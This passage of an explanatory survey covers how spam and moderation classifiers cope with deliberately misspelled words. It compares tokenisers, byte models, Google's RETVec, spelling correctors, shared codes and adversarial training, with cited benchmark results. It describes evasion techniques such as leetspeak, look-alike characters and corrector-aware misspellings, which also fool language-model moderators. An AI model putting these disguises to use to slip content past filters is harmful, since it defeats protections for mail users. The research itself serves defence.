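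With overlapping n-grams, each occurrence of "prize" in spam affects the weight of "<pr". With word pieces, the program always reads "prize" as one piece, so only the weight of that piece changes. The pieces "pr" and "ze" get their weights from words such as "pride" and "zero". If those weights are zero, "Claim your free pr1ze" scores 0.1, the same as with a word dictionary.

Neural classifiers can do better than this sum because they read the pieces in order. A network trained on enough disguised words may learn what "pr", "1" and "ze" mean together. It may also learn to treat a digit in the middle of a word as suspicious, as Hummel and colleagues' classifier seems to have done.

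But the pieces of a misspelled word often have little in common with those of the correct word. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2022 test of two French versions of BERT, in which researchers took 100 misspelled words from each of three collections and compared their representations with those of the correct forms. The average similarity was 39% for medical texts, 27% for emails and 19% for legal texts, where 100% would mean identical representations.

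Misspellings also make classification less accurate. In a 2021 test that Sperduti and Moreo summarise, artificial misspellings reduced the accuracy of RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, by 33% at text classification and 30% at telling positive from negative opinions. Another study from that year tested hate speech detectors on 29 kinds of message, five of which involved altered spelling. BERT and two commercial systems had trouble with those five, although Google's Perspective did much better than the others.

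Word pieces may even be worse than whole words in some cases. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, trained the same small version of BERT with different ways of encoding text. The task was to sort news articles into four topics. They then ran three programs that search for the most damaging misspellings, including DeepWordBug, on 1,000 articles:

| Encoding | Accuracy before the attacks | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks |
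|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 89.4% | 32.3% | 63.9% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 90.8% | 29.2% | 67.8% |
| SentencePiece | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| fastText | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |

SentencePiece is a widely used program for building subword vocabularies. Both subword methods did slightly worse under attack than a list of whole words, which agrees with an earlier comparison by Pruthi and colleagues. One likely reason is that a misspelled word missing from a whole-word list only removes evidence, while the pieces of a misspelled word can also add misleading evidence. For example, if "pr" usually occurs in "project" and "ze" in a colleague's name, "pr1ze" could make a message look more legitimate. FastText did best of the four, as expected from its overlapping n-grams, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

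### Training with varied splits

If the weakness arises because examples of "prize" don't train the pieces "pr" and "ize", a designer can occasionally vary how the word is split during training. The model then has to give the same answer whether it receives "prize" as one piece, as "pr" and "ize", or as five letters. The vocabulary stays the same size.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. They started with StochasTok, an existing method that repeatedly picks a random piece and replaces it with two smaller pieces from the vocabulary. They found that it produces some splits more often than others and can't produce some at all. For example, it can't divide "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" unless "revol" or "volution" is in the vocabulary, because it must first form one of them. They therefore designed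 two alternatives that make all splits with the same number of cuts equally likely. One of these, Uniform-K, can also form pieces that cross the original boundaries.

Most of the experiments used Llama-1b, a language model with about a billion learned numbers. The researchers trained it further on 10,000 questions about the letters in words, each split in ten random ways. They tested it on the usual splits, on random ones, and on the most harmful splits that a search program could find:

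| Splits used in training | Usual splits | Random splits | Worst splits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual only | 94.0% | 64.2% | 6.1% |
| Uniform-K | 94.8% | 97.6% | 69.6% |

Training with varied splits removed the loss from random splitting and much of the loss from the worst splits. It didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary text or make the finished model slower. In a much smaller model trained from scratch, with 50 million parameters, varying the splits only in the first stage of training gave mild protection. Varying them in the later stage as well helped much more.

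These results don't show how well the method works against spam. Steger and colleagues changed how the text was split but not the text itself, so the model never had to read "pr1ze". A spammer can write "pr1ze" but can't control how the mail service splits it. The tests also covered only question answering, where recognising individual letters matters more than in most mail. The method may still help, because a model that has learned to read "prize" as "pr" and "ize" should make better use of the "pr" in a misspelling.

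### Characters and bytes

A model can also read single characters or bytes instead of word pieces. There are only 256 possible bytes, so with 768 numbers for each, as in BERT-base, the embedding table takes up less than 1 MB instead of 94 MB. Those bytes can represent any new spelling. Each letter in English text takes one byte, and "pr1ze" differs from "prize" in only one of five positions.

However, the letter "p" alone doesn't indicate whether a message is spam, so the network has to learn what each word means from longer sequences. It also has to learn from examples that "1" can stand for "i".

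*ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) showed that a standard Transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and large language models, can read bytes with only minor changes. The byte models were competitive with word-piece models, significantly more robust to noisy text, and better at tasks that depend on spelling or pronunciation.

Using bytes makes sequences longer. The average message in Gao and colleagues' Enron test had 190 words. At six bytes per word, including the space, that is 1,140 bytes, compared with perhaps 250 word pieces. Many of a Transformer's calculations grow in proportion to the length, so there would be about 4.6 times as many of them. A Transformer also compares each position with every other one, and there would be about 21 times as many of these comparisons. Text in other scripts can be longer still, since a Russian letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters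 take three.

Newer designs shorten the sequence inside the network. CANINE, which Google introduced in 2021, reads characters but combines every four positions into one before the calculations that take the most computing time. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta introduced in 2024, uses groups of bytes that vary in length. It starts a new group wherever a small network can't easily predict the next byte. A disguised word is harder to predict than a correctly spelled one, so it should end up in more groups and get more computing time. This would help the model read the word, but it would also let spammers make messages slower to check.

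### A text encoder in Gmail

Google researchers developed RETVec for spam and abuse detection. It still divides a message into words, but it calculates each word's embedding from its characters, so it needs no word list.

RETVec first writes each character's Unicode code as a 24-digit binary number. It does this for up to 16 characters per word, which makes 384 digits. More than 95% of the words in the training data had fewer than 16 characters. The codes for "i" and "1" differ in three digits, so "prize" and "pr1ze" differ in only 3 of the 384.

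A small network then turns the 384 digits into 256 numbers. Bursztein and colleagues trained it on 88.8 million different words from 157 languages and 8.88 million random strings. They made 20 versions of each, 16 of them with up to four typing errors. The network learned to place two versions of the same word close together and different words far apart. It has about 230,000 learned numbers and takes less than 1 MB, whereas a table of 32,000 word pieces with 256 numbers each takes about 33 MB.

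RETVec's embeddings represent spelling rather than meaning, so "price" and "pride" are likely to be near "prize" too, and the classifier has to separate them by context. The network also learned from words with at most a quarter of their characters changed, or about one character in a five-letter word, so two changes to "prize" are outside that range. A spammer could probably also get around RETVec by putting spaces between the letters, because it encodes each word separately.

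RETVec was the most robust encoding in the news article test. Attacks on it succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 71.3% for SentencePiece, and reduced its accuracy from 93.7% to 51.7%. Removing the small network raised the attack success rate only to 45.6%, so most of the improvement came from the binary codes. The network helped more with ordinary typing errors. Deleted characters remained the hardest of these errors to handle, probably because a deletion shifts all the later letters.

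Google (2023) reported that replacing the text encoder in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4%, and cut the classifier's use of Google's specialised AI chips by 83%. Part of the drop in chip use came from making the rest of the classifier smaller, which RETVec allowed without a loss of accuracy.

The 38% is easy to misread. Bursztein and colleagues describe a test on Google's internal data in which RETVec replaced SentencePiece and everything else stayed the same. With 0.80% of legitimate mail misclassified, the share of spam detected rose by about 0.51 percentage points. The new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one had missed, which means that the old one had missed about

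0.51 / 0.38 ≈ 1.3%

of all spam and the new one missed about 0.8%. The announcement probably refers to the same kind of figure, because a filter that already catches nearly 99% of spam can't catch 38% more.

This is still a large gain for a service of Gmail's size, and evidence from a filter in daily use is rare. But Google hasn't published how much of the additional spam contained disguised words. The new encoder also works better in many languages, and in the public tests it was slightly more accurate than subword encodings even on unaltered text, so some of the improvement may have come from these other advantages.

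### Large language models as filters

A mail service can also ask a large language model whether a message is spam. These models are trained on large amounts of internet text, including typing errors, slang and disguised words, so one may recognize "fr3e pr1ze" without special training. But most of them still use subword vocabularies and receive disguised words in fragments.

Steger and colleagues gave Llama-8b, which has about eight billion learned numbers, multiple-choice questions with randomly split words. They showed it ten solved examples but didn't train it further. Accuracy fell by between 1.9 and 7.4 percentage points on six sets of general questions, and from 83.9% to 70.3% on questions about the letters in words. The model could evidently still understand most of the text, although every question consisted of unfamiliar pieces. The best current models are much larger and should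 cope better, but this test, too, left the spelling unchanged.

Two studies mentioned earlier did change the spelling. In the study by Chai and colleagues, a language model that rephrased the tweets undid much of the damage to BERT, but in the study of COVID-19 misinformation, the models did worse as words were more heavily disguised. Neither study measured how much misspelled spam a current model would let through if it classified the mail itself.

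There is also less research on this question than one might expect. Sperduti and Moreo found that fewer papers on misspellings had appeared since the arrival of large language models, and hardly any new methods for handling misspellings. They suspect the reason is the cost of experiments.

The amount of computation matters even more to a mail service. A model with eight billion learned numbers performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations for each word piece, or four trillion for a message of 250 pieces. The toy filter needs one multiplication and one addition per known word. A service that handles billions of emails a day could run the language model only on messages that a simpler filter classifies with low confidence. But many disguised messages would never reach the language model, because the simpler filter can be wrong with high confidence, as the Enron test showed.

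## Can misspellings be corrected, or learned in advance?

A filter with a fixed vocabulary doesn't need an entry for "pr1ze" if another program corrects it to "prize" first. The toy filter would then give "Claim your free pr1ze" its full score of 2.2, and the dictionary would stay the same size. This works only if the program finds the right word. Some researchers instead give "prize" and its likely misspellings one shared code, or train the classifier on misspelled copies of its training messages.

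### Undoing character substitutions

The simplest corrector is a table that maps each symbol to one letter. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting toxic chat in games that replaces 1 with "i", 3 with "e", 4 with "a", 5 with "s" and 7 with "t". This turns "fr3e pr1ze" into "free prize". It would also turn "room 415" into "room ais", so a mail filter has to leave actual numbers unchanged. And because 1 always becomes "i", "c1aim" becomes "ciaim" instead of "claim".

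The Polish safety classifier in *Baszta* (2026) uses a fuller set of rules. They convert Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters, rejoin spaced-out letters, shorten runs of repeated letters and turn digits back into the letters they replaced, but leave real numbers and web addresses alone. Six kinds of disguise changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions without the rules and 3.0% with them, and look-alike characters no longer changed any. The developers warn that the rules mostly undo disguises the developers had produced themselves, so the test doesn't show what an adaptive attacker could do.

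*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) tested similar rules for detecting engagement bait on Facebook, meaning posts written to attract likes and comments. One rule removes a symbol that alternates with letters, as in "t-e-x-t". Another converts look-alikes, including 38 combinations such as "/\\" for "A". A classifier using fastText ranked a random bait post above a random ordinary post 79% of the time. This fell to 63.5% when the researchers disguised nearly every word, and the rules brought it back up to 75.1%. But the researchers had written the rules for five of the ten disguises in the test.

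### Finding the nearest word

A table can't restore missing or swapped letters. For those, a corrector can compare the unknown word with its vocabulary and pick the one that takes the fewest edits to reach. This works for "przie", but "prie" is one edit away from "prize", "price", "pride" and "prime". If the corrector picks the most common of these, probably "price", the classifier still doesn't apply the weight of "prize" to the message. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary words one character away from "like".

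Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, built a corrector that also accounts for how spammers disguise words. A hidden Markov model treats a visible sequence (here, the characters in the message) as the product of a hidden one (the letters the spammer had in mind). Lee and Ng arranged 45,475 English words as a tree, where words with the same beginning share a branch. The model moves through the tree letter by letter. At each step it can print a character and move on, print an extra character and stay put, or move on without printing. These moves can produce replaced, inserted and missing characters, respectively.

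The probability of a path through the tree is

P(path, text) = Π P(move) × P(printed character | intended letter)

where the second factor applies only to moves that print something. Common words have more probable paths. The program searches for the most probable path that prints the message exactly as it arrived, and reads the intended words off it.

The misspelling "pr1ze" could stand for "prize" or "price". Suppose, using made-up numbers, that "price" is four times as common as "prize", and that spammers write "z" for an intended "z" 90% of the time and for an intended "c" 0.1% of the time. Both words need "1" substituted for "i", so the probability of that change cancels out. "Prize" is then 225 times as likely as "price" (0.9 against 4 × 0.001). For "prie", either word would have lost one letter, so the more common "price" is more likely.

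Lee and Ng had only 160 lines of hand-annotated spam, too few to estimate how often each symbol stands for each letter. They based these probabilities partly on whether the two characters look or sound alike, so the model can interpret substitutions absent from the training lines. The model restored 796 of 849 disguised words (93.8%) in other spam. It also decoded 59 of 60 spellings of "Viagra" from Cockerham's web page, failing only on "viaverga", which became "via verge".

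However, the model processed only 240 characters a second, so a message of 1,140 characters would take almost five seconds. A service with a billion such messages a day would need about 55,000 processors of that speed. Conference slides from 2006 on the website of Virus Bulletin, a security organisation, described this as too slow for company spam filters and put the accuracy of a faster edit-distance method at 75%. *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* (2007) describes a version that merges states with the same printing probabilities, which greatly reduces the number of states while keeping accuracy high.

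The model also changed correct words that weren't in the dictionary, turning "Panasonic" into "pan sonic", "Kournikova" into "our nikolai" and "teetotalers" into "the totallers". Lee and Ng added a second route through the model that can spell out unknown words from common letter pairs. With this route, the model preserved 80 of 162 such words, but the share of disguised words it restored fell to 92.0%.

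Lee and Ng argued that a spam filter could do without the second route, because they never saw the model turn an innocent unknown word into a spam word. But changing an innocent word to any other word can also remove evidence that the message is legitimate, as it would if a supplier's name had a negative weight. They measured how many words the model restored, but didn't run a spam filter on the output.

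They also tried to detect disguised text without decoding it, since a disguise is a strong sign of spam. A classifier using four simple measurements, including the number of words missing from the dictionary, classified 70% of the lines correctly. A pair of hidden Markov models, one for disguised text and one for ordinary text, reached 84%. Ordinary mail can also look disguised because it contains many typing errors, unusual web addresses and emoticons.

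### Using the surrounding words

Lee and Ng's model processes each word without using the words around it. A person reading "claim your free prie" would use the surrounding words to recognise "prie" as "prize".

*Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents a corrector that takes context into account. Before testing it, the researchers measured how misspellings affect classifiers. They took 2,380 comments that Google's Perspective had scored above 0.5 for toxicity and misspelled the most toxic word in each, using at most two edits. The predicted toxicity fell by 32%. They also trained a naive Bayes spam filter with a fixed dictionary of 2,500 words. Misspelling the most informative words lowered its accuracy from 98% to 72%. Half of the test emails were spam, and only the spam was altered, so the share of spam it caught must have fallen by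 about 52 percentage points.

Their corrector lists the vocabulary words that are the fewest edits away from the misspelling, then compares their embeddings with those of the neighbouring words. For a candidate c with embedding v_c, it calculates

distance = min ‖Σ aᵢvᵢ − v_c‖² / ‖v_c‖

where the vᵢ are the embeddings of the neighbours and the program chooses the numbers aᵢ that bring the sum as close to v_c as possible. It repeats this for the nearest one, two, three and four words on each side, giving the closest neighbours the most influence, and picks the candidate with the smallest total.

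| Corrector | Right word restored, toxic comments | Right word restored, spam |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| Ekphrasis, made for social media | 71.3% | 63.9% |
| PyEnchant, a general spelling checker | 47.6% | 61.8% |
| Google's spelling checker | 32.3% | 52.6% |

After correction, the toxicity scores came closer to the originals than with the other three programs, and the spam filter regained more of its accuracy.

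The gain was much smaller on misspellings that people had actually written. Gong and colleagues tested a hate speech classifier on 571 tweets with spelling errors. Correction raised the share of racist tweets the classifier detected from 61.7% to 68.1%, but reduced the share of sexist tweets it detected from 77.5% to 76.7%. In one sexist tweet, the corrector changed "kys", an abbreviation for "kill yourself", to "keys", and in another it changed "nsw" (New South Wales) to "new". Gong and colleagues had already added common slang from the training tweets to the corrector's vocabulary, but these abbreviations weren't in it.

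### A corrector with a vocabulary of its own

The best-known test of correction as a defence is in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019). The classifiers labelled sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The attacker could insert, delete or swap letters, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, but could not change a word's first or last letter, or edit very common words or words of fewer than four letters. The attacker tried every permitted edit until one changed the classifier's decision. Some tests allowed a second edit.

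These edits hardly changed how people read the reviews' sentiment. In a check of 50 altered reviews that a classifier had misclassified, people still recognized the original sentiment in 48, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

Pruthi and colleagues tested four input formats. The last two columns give the accuracy with their defence, a word recogniser that corrects the sentence before the classifier receives it:

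| Input format | No attack | One edit | Two edits | One edit, with recogniser | Two edits, with recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 63.2% | 54.0% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 55.2% | 48.4% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Classifiers that read characters or word pieces lost the most accuracy because each misspelling gives them a different input, so the attacker has more chances to find one that causes an error. In classifiers that read whole words, nearly every misspelling becomes the same unknown symbol.

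The recogniser describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so "prize" and "przie" have the same description. A neural network uses the descriptions of all the words in a sentence to predict the intended word at each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on reviews that they had misspelled at random.

The recogniser can only return words from its own fixed vocabulary, which is capped at 10,000 words. It often returns the unknown symbol for rare and unseen words, so it has the same weakness as the filter it protects. More than 5% of the words in the test reviews had never occurred in the recogniser's training reviews.

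As a fallback, the program can pass the original string on to the classifier, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or consult a second recogniser with a 78,470-word vocabulary, trained on a larger collection of reviews.

| Fallback | Words wrong per 100 | Different inputs per 100 misspellings | BERT's accuracy after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the string on | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0% |
| Second recogniser | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0% |
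| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0% |

The second recogniser made the fewest mistakes, but the neutral word gave the best protection because it leaves an attacker few options, even when it's the wrong word. The third column shows sensitivity, Pruthi and colleagues' term for the number of different inputs an attacker can create for the classifier by misspelling a word in different ways.

A neutral word is less helpful in a spam filter. If "refinancing" isn't among the 10,000 words, replacing its misspelling with "a" removes the evidence of spam, as dropping an unseen word does. The neutral fallback also replaces correctly spelled words that aren't in the recogniser's vocabulary. When Pruthi and colleagues tested BERT on judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, the fallback lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser changed names that were already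 correct.

### Giving similar words the same code

A corrector has to guess which word the writer meant. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) avoid some of these guesses by assigning one shared code to words that are easily confused. The classifier then trains on codes instead of words.

The method starts with the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of English text and links any two that share a possible misspelling. "Prize" and "price" are linked because both can become "prie". In the simplest version, all words connected by a chain of links get the same code. A misspelling that isn't in the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, and a string that resembles no known word gets a code for unknown words.

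Chains can connect words that nobody would confuse, so a second version merges words only when it's worth the loss of information. It starts with a separate code for every word and keeps merging the pair of groups that most improves

Φ = γ·Fid + (1 − γ)·Stab

Stab (stability) is higher when misspellings of a word lead to fewer different codes, and Fid (fidelity) is higher when frequent words keep their own codes. If two words with frequencies a and b share a code, fidelity falls by 2ab/(a + b). Merging a common word with a rare one lowers fidelity by at most twice the rare word's frequency, while merging two common words lowers it much more. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3.

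With shared codes, a program can check every misspelling the attacker is allowed to make. Jones and colleagues allowed one edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. "The movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 possible versions, and the film reviews in one of their test sets averaged about 10⁹⁷. But most of these versions produce the same codes. If misspellings of "free" and "prize" could each lead to two codes, and the other words to one, "Claim your free prize" would have only four possible code sequences. The program runs the classifier on all four, and if every answer is correct, no permitted misspelling can cause an error. In that test set, 66% of the reviews had only one possible code sequence.

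Across six language tasks, BERT with shared codes stayed correct under every permitted misspelling in 71.3% of cases. BERT with the recogniser from Pruthi and colleagues scored 35.3%, even though the attacker tried only a tiny fraction of the possible misspellings. Ordinary BERT scored 6.6%.

In exchange, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 86.2% to 76.1%. That is a large loss for a mail service, because most people who write to its users aren't trying to deceive the filter. If "prize" and "price" shared a code, the filter would also learn one weight for both, and everyday messages about prices would make "prize" weaker evidence of spam.

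The guarantee doesn't cover digits, split words or second edits. "Pr1ze" isn't covered unless a character table first changes the "1" to "i". A spammer who learned which misspellings aren't covered would use those.

### Embeddings based on spelling and meaning

Bhalerao and colleagues tried a less drastic approach, in which similar spellings get similar embeddings instead of the same code. They grouped the vocabulary by spelling, picked one word from each group, and described every word by its similarity to the roughly 385 words they had picked. For two different words, the similarity is

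(length of the shorter word) / (number of edits between them)

If "size" were one of the reference words, "prize" would score 4/2, or 2, and "pr1ze" would score 4/3, or about 1.3. A small network then learned to predict a word's neighbours from these scores, so that its embeddings also reflect meaning. The program can calculate these similarities for any string, so "pr1ze" gets an embedding even if it never appeared in training.

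On the Facebook posts, the disguises lowered this method's ranking score less than any other method's. With the character rules in place, it fell only from 70.4% to 67.3%. But fastText, which uses the overlapping character n-grams described earlier, scored 75.1% on disguised posts with the same rules, higher than the new embeddings scored on unaltered ones. FastText with the rules was therefore the better choice here.

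### Training on misspelled copies

A designer can also add misspelled copies of messages to the training data instead of correcting incoming messages. If "pr1ze" occurs in those copies, the filter learns a weight for it before any spammer uses it.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested this on seven hate speech classifiers. One attack swapped two inner letters of each word at random, and another replaced letters with digits according to a fixed table, a style known as leetspeak. As a defence, they doubled the training data by adding an altered copy of every text. They also tried running an ordinary spelling checker on the swapped letters. The table gives results for four of the classifiers. The numbers are F1 scores for hate speech, which combine the share of hateful texts detected with the share of detections that were correct:

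| Classifier | No attack | Swaps | Swaps, after training | Swaps, with spelling checker | Leetspeak | Leetspeak, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Word n-grams, tweets | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Neural network (LSTM), tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Neural network (CNN+GRU), tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.76 |

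Leetspeak did the most damage to the word-based classifiers, but training on altered copies undid nearly all of it. A fixed table gives each word one altered spelling, so a single altered copy is enough to add that spelling to the vocabulary. As Gröndahl and colleagues point out, a program could also reverse the leetspeak table. Random swaps are harder to learn because they can produce many spellings of the same word. "Prize" has three and "refinancing" has 32, but a single copy contains only one of them.

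Training had no useful effect on the word-based classifiers when the attacker deleted all the spaces. Each comment became one long unseen word, so training on it would help only if exactly the same comment appeared again. The two character-based classifiers recovered completely.

Pruthi and colleagues got much worse results from training. Training on examples that had fooled BERT raised its accuracy after one edit only from 45.8% to 47.0%, and training on random misspellings lowered it to 41.0%. The results probably differ because Gröndahl and colleagues altered words without testing the changes on the classifier, whereas Pruthi and colleagues searched for an edit that still made the retrained classifier err. A spammer who sends one batch of random misspellings is closer to Gröndahl's attack, and one who can keep testing messages against the filter is closer to Pruthi's.

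### Disguises that weren't in the training data

Training data can't include every misspelling, so a classifier needs to handle some it hasn't seen. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2018 experiment in which translation and grammar programs trained on one kind of misspelling did noticeably worse on other kinds. They add that people's misspellings change over time, so altered copies of training texts go out of date.

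Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained text-message spam classifiers on some kinds of altered message and tested them on others. When the new edits were similar to the old ones, the classifiers did at most 2.3 percentage points worse than on edits they had trained on. The gap was 4.0 points for reordered text and 19.8 for look-alike characters. This fits how classifiers divide text. A swapped letter produces a new arrangement of familiar characters, but the classifier may have learned nothing about a Cyrillic look-alike.

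Salman and colleagues got better results by combining several classifiers that split text in different ways, including one trained on altered messages. The combination marks a message as spam even if only a minority of the classifiers flag it. Disguised spam then has to get past nearly all of them, but so does a legitimate message with unusual wording, and false positives rose. They recommend requiring more votes where losing a legitimate message would do the most harm, as with login codes from a bank.

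In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), further training worked far better against added sentences than against altered spelling. Training on one kind of added sentence lowered the success rate of such attacks by about 20 percentage points and also helped against other kinds. Training on altered characters lowered the success rate of the same kind of attack by only 5.8 points, and that of Unicode tricks by 3.7.

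Training and correction can also work together. The Polish classifier had already been trained on leetspeak, but leetspeak still changed 7.1% of its decisions. Adding the character rules reduced this to 2.4%.

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) propose retraining the classifier whenever a new kind of disguise appears. Their system uses a language model to suggest what an altered text might mean, then gives the classifier both the text and the interpretation. It also retrains the classifier on examples of older disguises so that it can still recognize them. The system outperformed both fixed detectors and other methods of continual training. However, someone must first collect and label examples of each new disguise, so the system has the same delay as a growing dictionary, though training on one kind of disguise may cover a whole family of spellings.

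Disguised words can also get past large language models. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 of them on Chinese posts in which some characters had been altered but remained visually recognisable. Across 176,916 comparisons, the models moderated the altered posts less accurately than the originals. Some errors came from misreading the characters, some from failing to work out the message, and others from misjudging the message once it had been worked out.

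### Spammers who know the corrector

A spammer can test spellings on a copy of the corrector, just as with a filter. The most useful misspellings are the ones the corrector changes into a harmless word. If it turns "prie", meant as "prize", into "price", the filter receives an ordinary word with no sign of the misspelling. A spammer can also write "price" for "prize" directly, because most correctors don't change words that are in their vocabulary.

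A filter can limit this damage by counting the original string as well as the corrected word. SpamAssassin does something similar when it adds a lowercase copy of a word and keeps the original. With both counted, "Pr1ze" would contribute the weight of "prize" and, once the filter has learned it, a weight of its own. Keeping the original also preserves the evidence that someone disguised a word, which Hummel and colleagues lost when they normalised a spam message. It protects names too, since the filter can still recognise "Panasonic" if the corrector produces "pan sonic". However, counting both makes the list of features longer, and wrong corrections add some noise.

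Spelling correction doesn't help with words that have no correct form to restore. A corrector that looks for the nearest word would change "seggs" to "eggs", which is one edit away, rather than "sex", which is three. It might change "unalive" to "alive", which reverses the meaning. Sperduti and Moreo note that even ordinary spelling has no single standard, giving the example of "labor" and "labour". The filter has to learn coined words as new vocabulary, from messages in which people use them.
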